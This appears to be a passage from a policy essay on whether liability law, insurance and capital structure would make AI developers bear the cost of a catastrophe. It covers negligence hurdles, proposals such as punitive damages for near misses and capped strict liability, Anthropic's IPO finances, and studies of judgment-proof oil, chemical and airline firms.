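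Some contributions to the pandemic would carry no legal liability. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, gives the example of a leading developer that publishes details of its training methods. This helps slower companies catch up, and the leaders respond by moving faster and taking less care. Weil thinks it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to make the developer that published the details pay for the resulting harm.

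### Which losses count

Even if the victims win, courts will not award compensation for most of the $16 trillion. Ramakrishnan explains that negligence law protects people against purely financial losses and emotional injuries only in narrow circumstances. A restaurant that closes because its customers are afraid of infection would probably recover nothing.

Lost output, anxiety and depression make up $9.2 trillion of Cutler and Summers's estimate. Courts would not award most of that, although people who became ill could claim their lost wages. That leaves about $7 trillion for deaths and lasting illness, or 43% of the total. Viscusi observed that courts usually award less for a death than the value of a statistical life. If they awarded a third as much, the developer would owe about $2.4 trillion, or 15% of the total harm.

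#### Victims abroad

A pandemic would spread beyond the US, and foreign victims might find it harder to sue. American judges can dismiss a case that they think belongs in another country. In 1986, a federal court did this with the claims over a gas leak that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The leak came from a plant run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, which settled in India in 1989 for $470 million.

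By Viscusi's figures, the United States suffered about 43% of the worldwide cost of Covid-19 deaths. If the harm from an AI catastrophe were spread the same way and only Americans could recover damages, counting the harm to other countries would more than double the total without changing what the developer pays, so the developer's share would fall by more than half.

American victims of a foreign developer might win in a US court but be unable to collect if the company keeps its assets abroad. Weil suggests treaties in which countries agree to enforce each other's judgments. He also warns that strict liability rules in one country could push developers to move to another.

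### A rough estimate of *π*

Nobody knows how a court would decide such a case, so the percentages below are illustrative guesses. Each chance assumes the victims have won on the points above it. The payments are for a company worth $1 trillion and leave out any business it would lose.

| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Court finds that the developer owed a duty | 40% | 60% | 90% |
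| Victims prove carelessness | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Victims prove causation | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| **Chance that the victims win** | 1.6% | 9.6% | 58% |
| Part of the harm that the award covers | 10% | 15% | 40% |
| **Average *π*** | 0.2% | 1.4% | 23% |
| Company's average payment | $16 billion | $96 billion | $576 billion |
| **Payment as a share of the $16 trillion harm** | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3.6% |

The company's share is lower than *π* because even the smallest award, $1.6 trillion, would ruin it. Larger awards would therefore not change the last line of the table, but making it easier to prove carelessness or causation would.

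The RAND primer predicts that developers would often prefer to settle before a verdict because trials are expensive and risky. In the middle column, a company might pay roughly $96 billion to avoid a 9.6% chance of ruin. The company in the earlier example would lose $200 billion of business after any serious disaster, so the owners might lose more because of customers and regulators than because of the courts.

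The size of the award matters more in a $20 billion accident, because the company could pay in full. If the victims had a 40% chance of winning compensation for half the harm, *π* would be 20% and the company would pay $4 billion on average. If everyone died, *π* would be zero.

### Government plans in late 2026

The Trump administration wants to rely on this body of law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks both argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On October 9, the president's new AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not specify the consequences if they failed to.

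Supporting existing law does not raise *π*. Eastland reports that legal experts doubt whether current cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough. Few precedents establish how careful developers must be or how to divide responsibility between a developer and the business or person using its model.

Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that on September 30 a bipartisan group of senators called for civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced models when someone misuses them. If a new law established only that developers owe a duty to the victims of misuse, the chance of winning in the middle column would rise from 9.6% to 16%, and the company's share from 0.6% to 1%. Criminal liability would differ from civil liability because a prison sentence would not be reduced if the company ran out of money.

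Anthropic has been promoting a draft bill of its own. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

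Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that Anthropic's draft bill would override state laws on frontier AI and prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would have to consider how blocking it would harm the developer. These provisions cover who can stop a model rather than who pays for the harm it does, but they could still weaken legal control over developers. After critics attacked the draft, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that its wording on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would revise it.

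Another approach is to protect developers from lawsuits. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a bargain in which developers receive immunity if they accept outside audits and disclose more about their systems. Ramakrishnan worries that developers have a reason to avoid testing. Immunity would remove that reason, but it would also cut *π* to zero for whatever it covered. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, is narrower and is not aimed at cases like the pandemic. It would protect developers that publish technical details of their models from lawsuits over mistakes that professionals such as doctors and lawyers make when using those models.

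#### Fines

Hashim notes that California, New York and Illinois are among the states with laws on frontier AI. The fines in California and New York are tiny compared with the harm from a catastrophe. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, as agreed between Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators in December 2025, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are for breaking rules on matters such as safety plans and incident reports, and the money does not go to victims.

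A $3 million fine is 0.015% of the cost of a $20 billion accident and about 0.00002% of the cost of a $16 trillion pandemic, and nobody could collect it after an extinction. A developer could break the rules many times before the fines came close to what it might lose in court. The laws may do more by creating evidence, since a company that publishes a safety plan and then ignores it gives a jury good reason to call it careless.

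### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's main proposal is to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe even if it doesn't happen. If a model causes a small disaster that could easily have been a huge one, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk.

Suppose releasing a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of the $16 trillion pandemic, an expected harm of $1.6 billion, and a 1% chance of a smaller outbreak that health officials contain after ten deaths, at a cost of $100 million. To make the developer bear the whole expected cost of the pandemic, a court would have to add $160 billion to the damages for the smaller outbreak. A $1 trillion company could pay that. Its share of the pandemic risk would rise from at most 6% to 100%, without anyone having to sue after the pandemic.

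The method works less well if warnings are rare compared with the larger risk. For a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and the same 1% chance of a near miss, the award would have to be $8.2 trillion, which the company might again be unable to pay. Weil accepts that some of the worst risks may give no warning, and that his proposal would do nothing about those risks.

American courts would also have to change how they award punitive damages. They normally require malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing an award on injuries that never occurred. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards much above nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. Applying that ratio would reduce the $160 billion award to about $900 million, which adds only $9 million to the developer's expected costs. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make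 these changes, but a state legislature cannot overrule the Supreme Court on the Constitution.

Developers might respond by preventing the near misses and leaving the larger danger in place. For example, a filter might stop amateurs from making a crude virus but not an expert from making a much worse one. Weil proposes making the award depend on how closely the two risks are linked, so that developers pay most when precautions against the smaller accident would also have reduced the larger risk. Courts would have to estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster and how much a given precaution would have changed it.

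### Sharing the bill among developers

Friedman wants other developers to pay what the responsible one cannot. He models this on the state funds that use money from other insurers to cover a failed insurance company's customers.

In the middle column of the table, the victims win $2.4 trillion from a company worth $1 trillion. If four other companies of the same size covered the remaining $1.4 trillion, they would pay an average of $350 billion each. The industry would then bear 15% of the harm instead of 6%. The company that caused the pandemic would still bear 6%, so the extra pressure on it would have to come from its rivals. They would have a reason to inspect its safety work, agree on common standards and share methods for controlling models.

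A company may take more risks if others help pay for the damage. Friedman would therefore make the responsible company use up everything it has before the others pay anything, so that it has as much to lose as it does now. If the others paid earlier, to keep a useful developer in business, the company would have less to lose, so he suggests that it could receive the money as a loan.

Dividing the bill is also difficult. Friedman would charge riskier companies more, and suggests estimating risk from their computing power, the size of their models and their revenue from AI. These mostly measure size, so a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one. Friedman acknowledges that the proposal also depends on the victims winning their case. With a 90% chance that they lose, the other developers have much less reason to worry.

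#### An insurer that developers own

Developers could share the risk in advance through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual that would enforce safety standards, review its members' accidents and fund safety research. The article argues that ordinary lawsuits are too slow, and that most end in settlements drafted by lawyers rather than in expert investigations of what went wrong.

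A mutual would not change *π*, but it would change when developers pay. A company that ignores a small chance of a huge judgment would still have to pay a premium every year, and the premium could rise if inspectors found a problem. Such arrangements can force a company to change. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* describes how one nuclear utility ignored warnings from the industry's own inspection body. The inspection body then took the warnings to the utility's board and the government regulator, and this led to the dismissal of the chief executive and chief operating officer.

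But a mutual has only its members' money. Five developers together worth $5 trillion could not insure a $16 trillion loss, and a disaster that turned the public against AI would reduce the value of all five just when they had to pay. The members would also have to let competitors, or their inspectors, examine their most valuable secrets.

### Capped liability on the nuclear model

The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957, combines several of these ideas. Operators of nuclear plants must buy insurance for harm to the public. If an accident costs more than the policy covers, every operator contributes to a second fund. Together the insurance and the fund came to about $16 billion in 2024, and Congress would decide how to deal with any losses above that.

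*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* adapts this system to AI. Developers would be strictly liable for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Only the developer would be liable, not its suppliers or the businesses using its model, so courts would not have to divide the blame. Developers would have to carry insurance, and the law would cap what they owe. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) compares compulsory insurance of this kind to car insurance, which guarantees victims at least some money.

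Trout defends the cap by arguing that insurers will not sell unlimited cover at an affordable price, and that a company can't pay more than it has anyway. He wants a cap well above what a developer could pay on its own, but doubts that raising it far beyond about $200 billion would make developers any more careful. However, a company worth $1 trillion could pay well over $200 billion itself. Trout later estimated that commercial insurers could cover at most $20 billion for one company, so a mutual insurer or the government would probably have to cover the rest of the $200 billion.

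With a $200 billion cap, a developer would pay for all the harm from a $20 billion accident that the victims could trace to its model. After the $16 trillion pandemic, it would pay for at most 1.25% of the harm, compared with 6% under current law. The victims would no longer have to prove carelessness, which would raise their chance of winning in the middle column from 9.6% to 24%. But the cap would reduce the developer's average payment to $48 billion, half of what it would be under current law. The developer would pay more on average than under current law only if the cap were above $400 billion. In the high column, the $200 billion cap would cut the average payment from $576 billion to $144 billion.

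Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability in general because it makes developers pay for all the harm their models do, but they receive only part of the benefit. He fears that they would hold back useful abilities, such as medical diagnosis or writing code that a few people might misuse. He also thinks a company's lawyers would have less influence, because they could no longer tell its leaders that following the best safety practices might save the company from ruin. Trout accepts that the benefits to other people matter, and gives them as another reason to cap what developers pay. He expects the government to act as the insurer for risks that nobody can insure, so taxpayers would bear the cost.

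## How much developers, insurers and shareholders could pay

Most of the estimates so far have assumed a developer worth a round $1 trillion. A more exact figure is now possible for at least one company, because Anthropic published a prospectus on October 26, 2026, ahead of its stock market listing. Its shares began trading on November 19 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

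The price has swung widely since then. Shares sold for $83 in the offering and first traded at $111.50 (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The price later fell as low as $73.85 but was back to about $110 by December 1 (Scott 2026, *Anthropic (NASDAQ: ANT) Stock's 49% Rebound Puts It At Center Of AI Market Debate*). On December 3 it reached $122.14, which made the company worth nearly $2.2 trillion (ABC Bourse 2026, *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%*).

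At the lowest share price, Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion, so its owners could have borne at most 8% of a $16 trillion harm. That maximum rose to 14% in under two weeks. In mid-2025, when investors valued the company at about $60 billion, it was 0.4%. Anthropic now has much more to lose because it has grown, though a collapse in AI share prices could reverse that just as fast.

### What victims could collect from Anthropic

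Market value measures what the owners could lose. Victims could collect far less, because most of the $2.2 trillion reflects profits that investors expect in future years. A court cannot seize those profits, and after a catastrophe the company might never earn them.

Cash is a better guide to what victims could get. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* (Parekh, 2026), though another count is about $10 billion lower. The company then received $91.6 billion from its public offering and $26 billion from a private share sale, according to *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (overfeed.news, 2026). Using the higher count, the total is about $249 billion, ignoring listing costs and whatever Anthropic has earned or spent since June.

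Anthropic has enough cash to pay for a $20 billion accident 12 times over, but that cash would cover only 1.6% of the damage from a pandemic that did $16 trillion of harm. The owners might lose all $2.2 trillion their shares are worth, but nearly $2 trillion of that loss would not go to victims.

Normally, a company with a valuable business can raise money by selling new shares. To raise $100 billion today, Anthropic would have to issue new shares worth less than 5% of the existing ones. If a catastrophe cut its value by 80%, that figure would rise to almost 25%, and investors would be reluctant to buy shares in a company that faced more lawsuits. Victims might still get part of the business, since a bankruptcy court can make creditors the new owners, but their stake would be worth little unless customers and staff stayed.

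The victims would also have to share the cash with Anthropic's suppliers. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts seven contracts for computing power and equipment, together worth $630 billion. Anthropic cannot cancel $441 billion (70%) of that. Parekh puts the total commitments at about $800 billion, as does Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

In a bankruptcy, people with injury claims generally rank no higher than suppliers whose contracts were broken. Suppose the victims of the pandemic win $2.4 trillion, the middle estimate of what the law would award, and the suppliers claim the full $441 billion. If they divide the $249 billion in proportion to their claims, the victims get $210 billion, which is 9 cents per dollar awarded and 1.3% of the total harm. The suppliers would probably claim less than the full amount, because they could rent the computers to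 someone else.

The same contracts could use up the cash long before any disaster. If the $441 billion fell due evenly over five years, Anthropic would owe $88 billion a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, which is $67 billion a year at that rate. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more than they cost in the first half of 2026, so it has enough money now, but it needs to keep growing for that to last. Fixed bills also make it expensive to delay a model as a precaution. On this schedule, a developer that held back its next model for six months would still owe $44 billion for computing power over that time.

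### Other developers

OpenAI is harder to assess because its shares do not trade publicly. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI might each list at more than $1 trillion during the year, but Parekh reports that OpenAI's listing is now likely in 2027. A value of $1 trillion is therefore a rough guess based on what the market might pay.

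OpenAI is also losing money. If it lost $10 billion a quarter, an accident that cost it $20 billion would equal six months of losses. Its investors have covered its losses in the hope of future growth, but they might not cover a legal bill.

Alphabet and Meta, each worth more than $1 trillion by Trout's figures, can draw on advertising profits. Google also plans to raise $80 billion for AI, according to Axios, which is four times the cost of the $20 billion accident.

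SpaceX, which now owns xAI, listed its shares in June, according to Parekh. Axios thought it might be worth more than $1 trillion, but that value would include its rocket and satellite businesses. If SpaceX keeps its AI division in a separate subsidiary, limited liability might protect the rest of the group. A subsidiary worth $250 billion, for example, could pay at most 1.6% of the $16 trillion harm, compared with 6% for a whole company worth $1 trillion.

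| Developer | Value of the company (*V*) | Cost of a $20 billion accident, as a share of *V* | Most its owners could bear of a $16 trillion harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | $2.2 trillion (December 3) | 0.9% | 14% |
| SpaceX, including its AI division | over $1 trillion (rough guess) | under 2% | over 6% |
| OpenAI | about $1 trillion (rough guess) | 2% | 6% |
| Alphabet | over $1 trillion | under 2% | over 6% |
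| Meta | over $1 trillion | under 2% | over 6% |

The owners of all five companies have enough at stake to bear the whole cost of the smaller accident. The last column assumes they lose everything, which is unlikely if the only threat is a lawsuit. With a 9.6% chance that the victims win, Anthropic's owners would lose $211 billion on average, or 1.3% of the harm. For a company this valuable, the reaction of customers and regulators could matter much more than the verdict. If they also halved the company's value whatever the courts decided, the owners would bear 7.5% of the harm.

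Anthropic's bankruptcy would also hurt two of its main competitors, Google and xAI, which gives them some reason to care how safely it operates. Anthropic has a contract worth about $115 billion with Google Cloud, according to Parekh, and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1: Reconstructed From the Record* (2026) describes a reported deal under which Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month.

### What insurers cover and exclude

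Insurance could give victims more than a developer can pay itself. But Anthropic says in its prospectus that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also warns that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

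Anthropic has already faced a much smaller loss that its insurance did not fully cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). In 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of training its models on pirated books. Its lawyers had told the court that the damages could be "potentially business-threatening", according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. The settlement was less than a tenth of the $20 billion that Trout thinks commercial insurers could cover, though a copyright dispute is a poor guide to how insurers would treat an accident.

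Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without a limit. If a customer's client sued the customer for $5 billion over a mistake by Claude, and the indemnity covered that kind of claim, Anthropic would have to pay. This raises *π* for harm that leads to claims against customers, but it doesn't help a stranger who has no such claim. Even with an uncapped indemnity, Anthropic can't pay more than it is worth.

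Other businesses are losing insurance against AI accidents. Great American, Chubb and W. R. Berkley asked regulators to let them exclude a wide range of AI liabilities from corporate policies, according to AllMind's *AI is too risky to insure* (2026). CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a news report that state insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of such requests.

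Insurers fear many claims at once more than a single large one. AllMind cites a figure of $400 million from the insurance broker Aon as a loss that an insurer could absorb. If one house burns down, premiums from thousands of other homeowners pay to rebuild it. But if 10,000 companies use the same faulty model and each loses $10 million on the same day, the insurers owe $100 billion and have few unaffected customers whose premiums could cover it.

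An insurance exclusion affects large and small companies differently. If Anthropic could not insure itself against a $20 billion accident, its owners would pay the whole bill, which would give them a strong reason to prevent it. A small company that caused such an accident using Anthropic's model might be unable to pay anything, leaving the victims with nothing unless they won a case against Anthropic.

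#### How much the insurance market could pay

S&P Global's analysts expect that insurers will lack the capacity to cover some large data centres in full, because a single site can be worth $20 billion to $30 billion. Insurers have long experience of fires and storms, but know much less about what a model might do. Trout's estimate of $20 billion is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for a developer.

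Property and casualty insurers cover things like buildings, cars and lawsuits. If all of these insurers in the US together had $1 trillion beyond what they needed for expected claims, that money would cover about 6% of the $16 trillion harm. In practice they could not spend all of it this way, because it also has to be available for hurricanes and house fires. Insurers also invest in bonds and shares, which might lose value in a severe pandemic.

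Insurance for ordinary AI accidents could still grow. Semafor compares the present shortage with cyber insurance in the 2010s, when a lack of past data led insurers to misjudge the risk and lose a lot of money. They responded by raising premiums, narrowing coverage and building better models. But they could learn from hundreds of cyberattacks a year, and nobody can collect data on AI catastrophes in the same way.

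A developer can also set up a captive, an insurance company that it owns. OpenAI has discussed this but did not have a captive at the time, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. Moving $5 billion into a captive does not give the owners more to lose, because the money was already theirs. The move could help victims by keeping that money from going to computer suppliers, but a large claim would soon exhaust it.

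#### Why the premium has to follow the risk

Insurance can pay victims in full and still make the developer less careful. Suppose again that a developer can cut the yearly chance of a $20 billion accident from 2% to 1%. If it has no insurance and can pay for the accident itself, the lower risk saves its owners $200 million a year on average.

Now suppose the developer buys full insurance. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, a premium that matches the risk is $400 million without the precaution and $200 million with it, so the developer still saves $200 million by being careful. But if the insurer cannot tell careful developers from careless ones and charges them all $300 million, the precaution saves the developer nothing. Victims are better protected than they were without insurance, but the developer's share of the harm has fallen from 100% to zero, apart from any customers it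 would lose.

Insurers usually limit this problem by making the customer pay the first part of a loss. If the developer had to pay the first $2 billion, the precaution would save it $20 million a year even with a flat premium. Inspections could do more, but only if the inspectors knew which precautions worked.

An insurer can have a broader interest in safety than its customers. Trout, in a blog post for LawAI, gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses next to it. The owner has little reason to consider that benefit, but a company that insures the whole neighbourhood has good reason to. Similarly, an insurer that covered every large developer would gain if one of them shared a useful safety method with the rest.

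However, the insurer has no financial reason to prevent harm above its policy limit. If the limit is $20 billion, a pandemic that does $16 trillion of harm costs the insurer the same as a $20 billion accident, and the payout covers about 0.1% of the harm. Even a perfectly priced premium would give a developer no reason to prevent harm above the limit.

Companies also buy insurance for their directors and executives, who might otherwise have to pay personally if shareholders sued them. Sellers reports that this insurance is becoming more expensive for Anthropic. The company pays the premium, so the increase affects its directors and executives mainly through the value of their shares.

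### Shareholders who own the rest of the economy

A founder may have almost all their wealth in one company. But an investor in an index fund, which buys shares across the whole stock market, also owns part of the developer's rivals and of the airlines, banks and shops that would suffer in a pandemic. This investor therefore bears more of the total harm than just the losses on their shares in the developer.

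Anthropic's listing did little to spread the existing owners' risk. According to Anthropic (2026), the company and its early shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, but only about 24 million of them, worth $2 billion, came from the shareholders.

The $16 trillion estimate for Covid includes $7.6 trillion of lost output. Workers would lose much of that in wages, and governments would lose some in taxes. If shareholders lost 15% of it in profits, their loss would be about $1.1 trillion. Adding Anthropic's $2.2 trillion value gives $3.3 trillion, so investors who together owned the whole market would bear up to 21% of the harm, compared with 14% through Anthropic alone. The difference would be about 5 percentage points instead of 7 if shareholders lost 10% of the output, or nearly 10 if they lost 20%.

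A backlash against the industry could add much more to investors' losses. If other developers were together worth $4 trillion and lost half their value, the same investors would lose another $2 trillion, and their share of the loss would reach 33%. This counts some losses twice, because the other developers' lost profits are also part of the lost output. More than half of the $16 trillion is the cost of death, illness and distress, which people suffer whether or not they own shares.

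#### How much risk each kind of owner would accept

In a simple example, a founder and an index investor each have $100,000 and care only about the average change in their wealth. The founder has all of it in one developer. The index investor has $3,000 in the developer and $97,000 in other companies. A release would double the developer's value if it went well. If it caused a disaster, it would ruin the developer and reduce the value of the rest of the market by 10%.

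The founder stands to gain $100,000 or lose $100,000, and so would accept up to a 50% risk of disaster. The index investor stands to gain $3,000 or lose $12,700, and so would accept no more than 19%. The index investor would accept less risk, despite having less money to lose, because their possible loss is more than four times their possible gain.

This difference shrinks if AI makes other companies more profitable. If a successful release also raised the rest of the market by 5%, the index investor would gain $7,850 and accept a risk of up to 38%. But if the developer's gain came entirely from taking business from rivals in the same fund, the investor would gain nothing and should refuse any risk. Index investors therefore have little reason to want American developers to race each other. They may have more reason to want a race with a Chinese developer whose shares the fund does not hold.

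#### Whether these owners have any influence

Index investors could not outvote Anthropic's founders, even if every other shareholder agreed that the company should slow down. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Shares without votes go mainly to business partners.

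Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the company's directors. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, so they would not lose money if its share price fell or make money if it raced for profit. Their influence therefore depends on their judgement rather than on how much of the risk falls on the company. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees can together overrule it.

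Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated public purpose. They can therefore consider harm that would never affect the share price, but the law does not specify how much weight to give it.

Alphabet and Meta also have shares with extra votes, which give their founders far more power than their financial stakes alone would. Outside investors have more influence over a company that needs their money, as OpenAI does. But index funds cannot easily use this influence, because they normally buy whatever companies are in the index and cannot sell one over its safety record.

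Diversified investors may also lack the information they need. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that Anthropic describes the dangers to its investors at length but says little about the dangers to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus about those. An index investor would have a financial reason to read it, since some of that harm would fall on other companies in the fund.

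Anthropic's existing prospectus is written for investors who consider only Anthropic's shares. It lists the risk that Anthropic might delay or restrict a model for more safety testing and lose ground to competitors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). An investor who also owns shares in those competitors would lose very little if a delay sent customers from one developer to another.

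## Whether firms that cannot pay for accidents take less care

Anthropic's owners could pay for a $20 billion accident, but only for a small part of a severe pandemic. Shavell's model predicts that a company in this position will take too little care to prevent the pandemic. Economists have tested this prediction on oil producers, chemical plants and airlines, which have enough accidents and leaks to measure.

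### Small oil and gas producers

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its owner has to plug it to keep it from leaking methane or polluting groundwater. This usually costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). If the owner goes bankrupt first, the well becomes an "orphan" and the public pays. Around 2000, four fifths of Texas producers had revenue below about $1 million a year, so plugging a few old wells could cost more than a company had.

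In 2001, Texas passed a law that made every oil and gas producer buy a bond, a form of insurance against costs the producer could not pay. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used this change to test whether small producers had been careless because bankruptcy protected them. Producers had to comply when they renewed their annual licences, over the 12 months from March 2002, so Boomhower could compare the output of companies that already had a bond with the output of companies that did not yet need one. For environmental damage, he compared the years before and after the law and checked the results against Louisiana.

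Many small oil and gas producers left the industry rather than buy the bond that a new rule required. Among the smallest fifth, 28% left in the year the rule took effect, up from 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the figure stayed at 7%. Companies that closed after the rule took effect left behind 65% fewer orphan wells per lease they had operated. Violations of water-protection rules fell by 25%, and blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well out of control, fell by 69%. Violations by large producers hardly changed, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

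Blowouts fell 51% compared with Louisiana, but this result is the weakest because Boomhower had only statewide counts and could not match blowouts to companies. Some of the improvement came from the worst producers closing rather than from the others taking more care. That still fits Shavell's model, in which companies that cannot pay for accidents also take on work they should avoid.

The bonds did not end the problem. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that 11 of 13 states required bonds too small to cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well. According to Oil & Gas Watch, Texas had more than 12,000 orphan wells in April 2026, 37% more than a year earlier.

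### Large companies with weak subsidiaries

Large companies can also escape liability through subsidiaries that cannot pay. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) studied what happened when the law made this easier. In 1998, the US Supreme Court ruled that a parent company normally owes nothing for cleaning up an insolvent subsidiary's toxic site unless the parent ran the site itself. Courts in some parts of the country had already applied a similar rule, while courts elsewhere had held parents liable if they controlled the subsidiary or could have.

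The ruling therefore gave parents new protection for about half the plants in the study and changed little for the rest. Akey and Appel followed plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, and compared plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. Where parents gained protection, plants released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground over the next five years. They were also 15% to 17% less likely to change production methods to cut pollution. Output and employment did not change, so the plants probably polluted more because they spent less on prevention. The effect was strongest at subsidiaries closest to insolvency, as the judgment-proof theory predicts.

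Plants report their own emissions, which is the main weakness of the data. If the ruling made some plants less careful about both reporting and pollution, the true effect could be larger. The study measures routine pollution, and a company might treat the risk of a disaster differently.

Large corporate groups seem to put their most polluting work in subsidiaries far below the parent company. According to the Strategic Management Society, Lee and Bansal examined 7,400 US sites belonging to 67 chemical groups. Only 6% of the sites did highly polluting work, and most of these were many layers below the parent. This pattern does not show whether the groups were trying to limit their liability, since a company might also use subsidiaries for tax reasons or keep businesses it has bought as separate companies.

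### Moving dangerous work to other companies

In 1973, Allied Chemical handed production of a pesticide called Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Kepone dust soon covered the factory floor, and fumes sometimes stopped traffic nearby. Regulators fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth only $32 (Alberini and Austin 1999, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*). A federal judge also fined Allied $13.2 million in 1976 for its own pollution.

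Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied whether many companies used small firms to avoid liability for hazards such as chemicals that cause cancer decades after a worker breathes them in. A small company can close long before those workers fall ill and sue. Using data on new firms across the US economy from 1967 to 1980, they found that more small firms entered risky industries as liability law became stricter. They concluded that larger companies were probably moving dangerous work out of reach of lawsuits.

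But they did not observe those transfers directly, and *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules* (Hamilton, 1998) shows that small firms could enter for another reason. If doubling a factory's output more than doubles the harm it does, stricter liability makes large factories more expensive to run, so each company produces less and new companies enter to supply the lost output. This can happen even if every company can pay for all the harm it causes.

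Alberini and Austin found some support for the original explanation in records of toxic spills from 1987 to 1995. In states that imposed strict liability on polluters, the pattern of spills was consistent with companies leaving riskier work to smaller firms. But the data covered whole states, and another version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* adds that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown.

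*Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) tracks the ownership of hundreds of thousands of oil and gas wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. About 8% changed hands each year, and low-value wells tended to go to smaller companies. Five years after a sale, wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than similar wells that had kept the same owner. Wells sold by one small company to another did worst. The sold wells may have differed in ways the data did not capture, and some small buyers have lower costs and can keep old wells running longer. Even so, a sale lets the original owner leave the plugging to a company that may never be able to afford it.

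### Profits and airline safety

In all these cases, a company gained by avoiding a bill, but companies with little money may also cut safety spending because they cannot afford it. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) examined whether 35 large US airlines had more accidents after less profitable years between 1957 and 1986. An operating margin that was 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million flights.

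The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own record, so it does not merely reflect some airlines having better managers. It was strongest among the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect for the largest. But accidents are so rare that the estimates are imprecise. Rose also could not determine whether unprofitable airlines took more risks because bankruptcy limited their losses, because they were short of cash, or because they cared less about their long-term reputation.

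A later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found instead that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News. The riskiest were those close to their profit targets, where a small cut to the safety budget might be enough to meet the target. If that is right, a company that is narrowly missing a goal can become less careful even if it is in no danger of bankruptcy. Akey and Appel also cite several studies in which companies near bankruptcy did not take more risk.

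### Who paid for Deepwater Horizon

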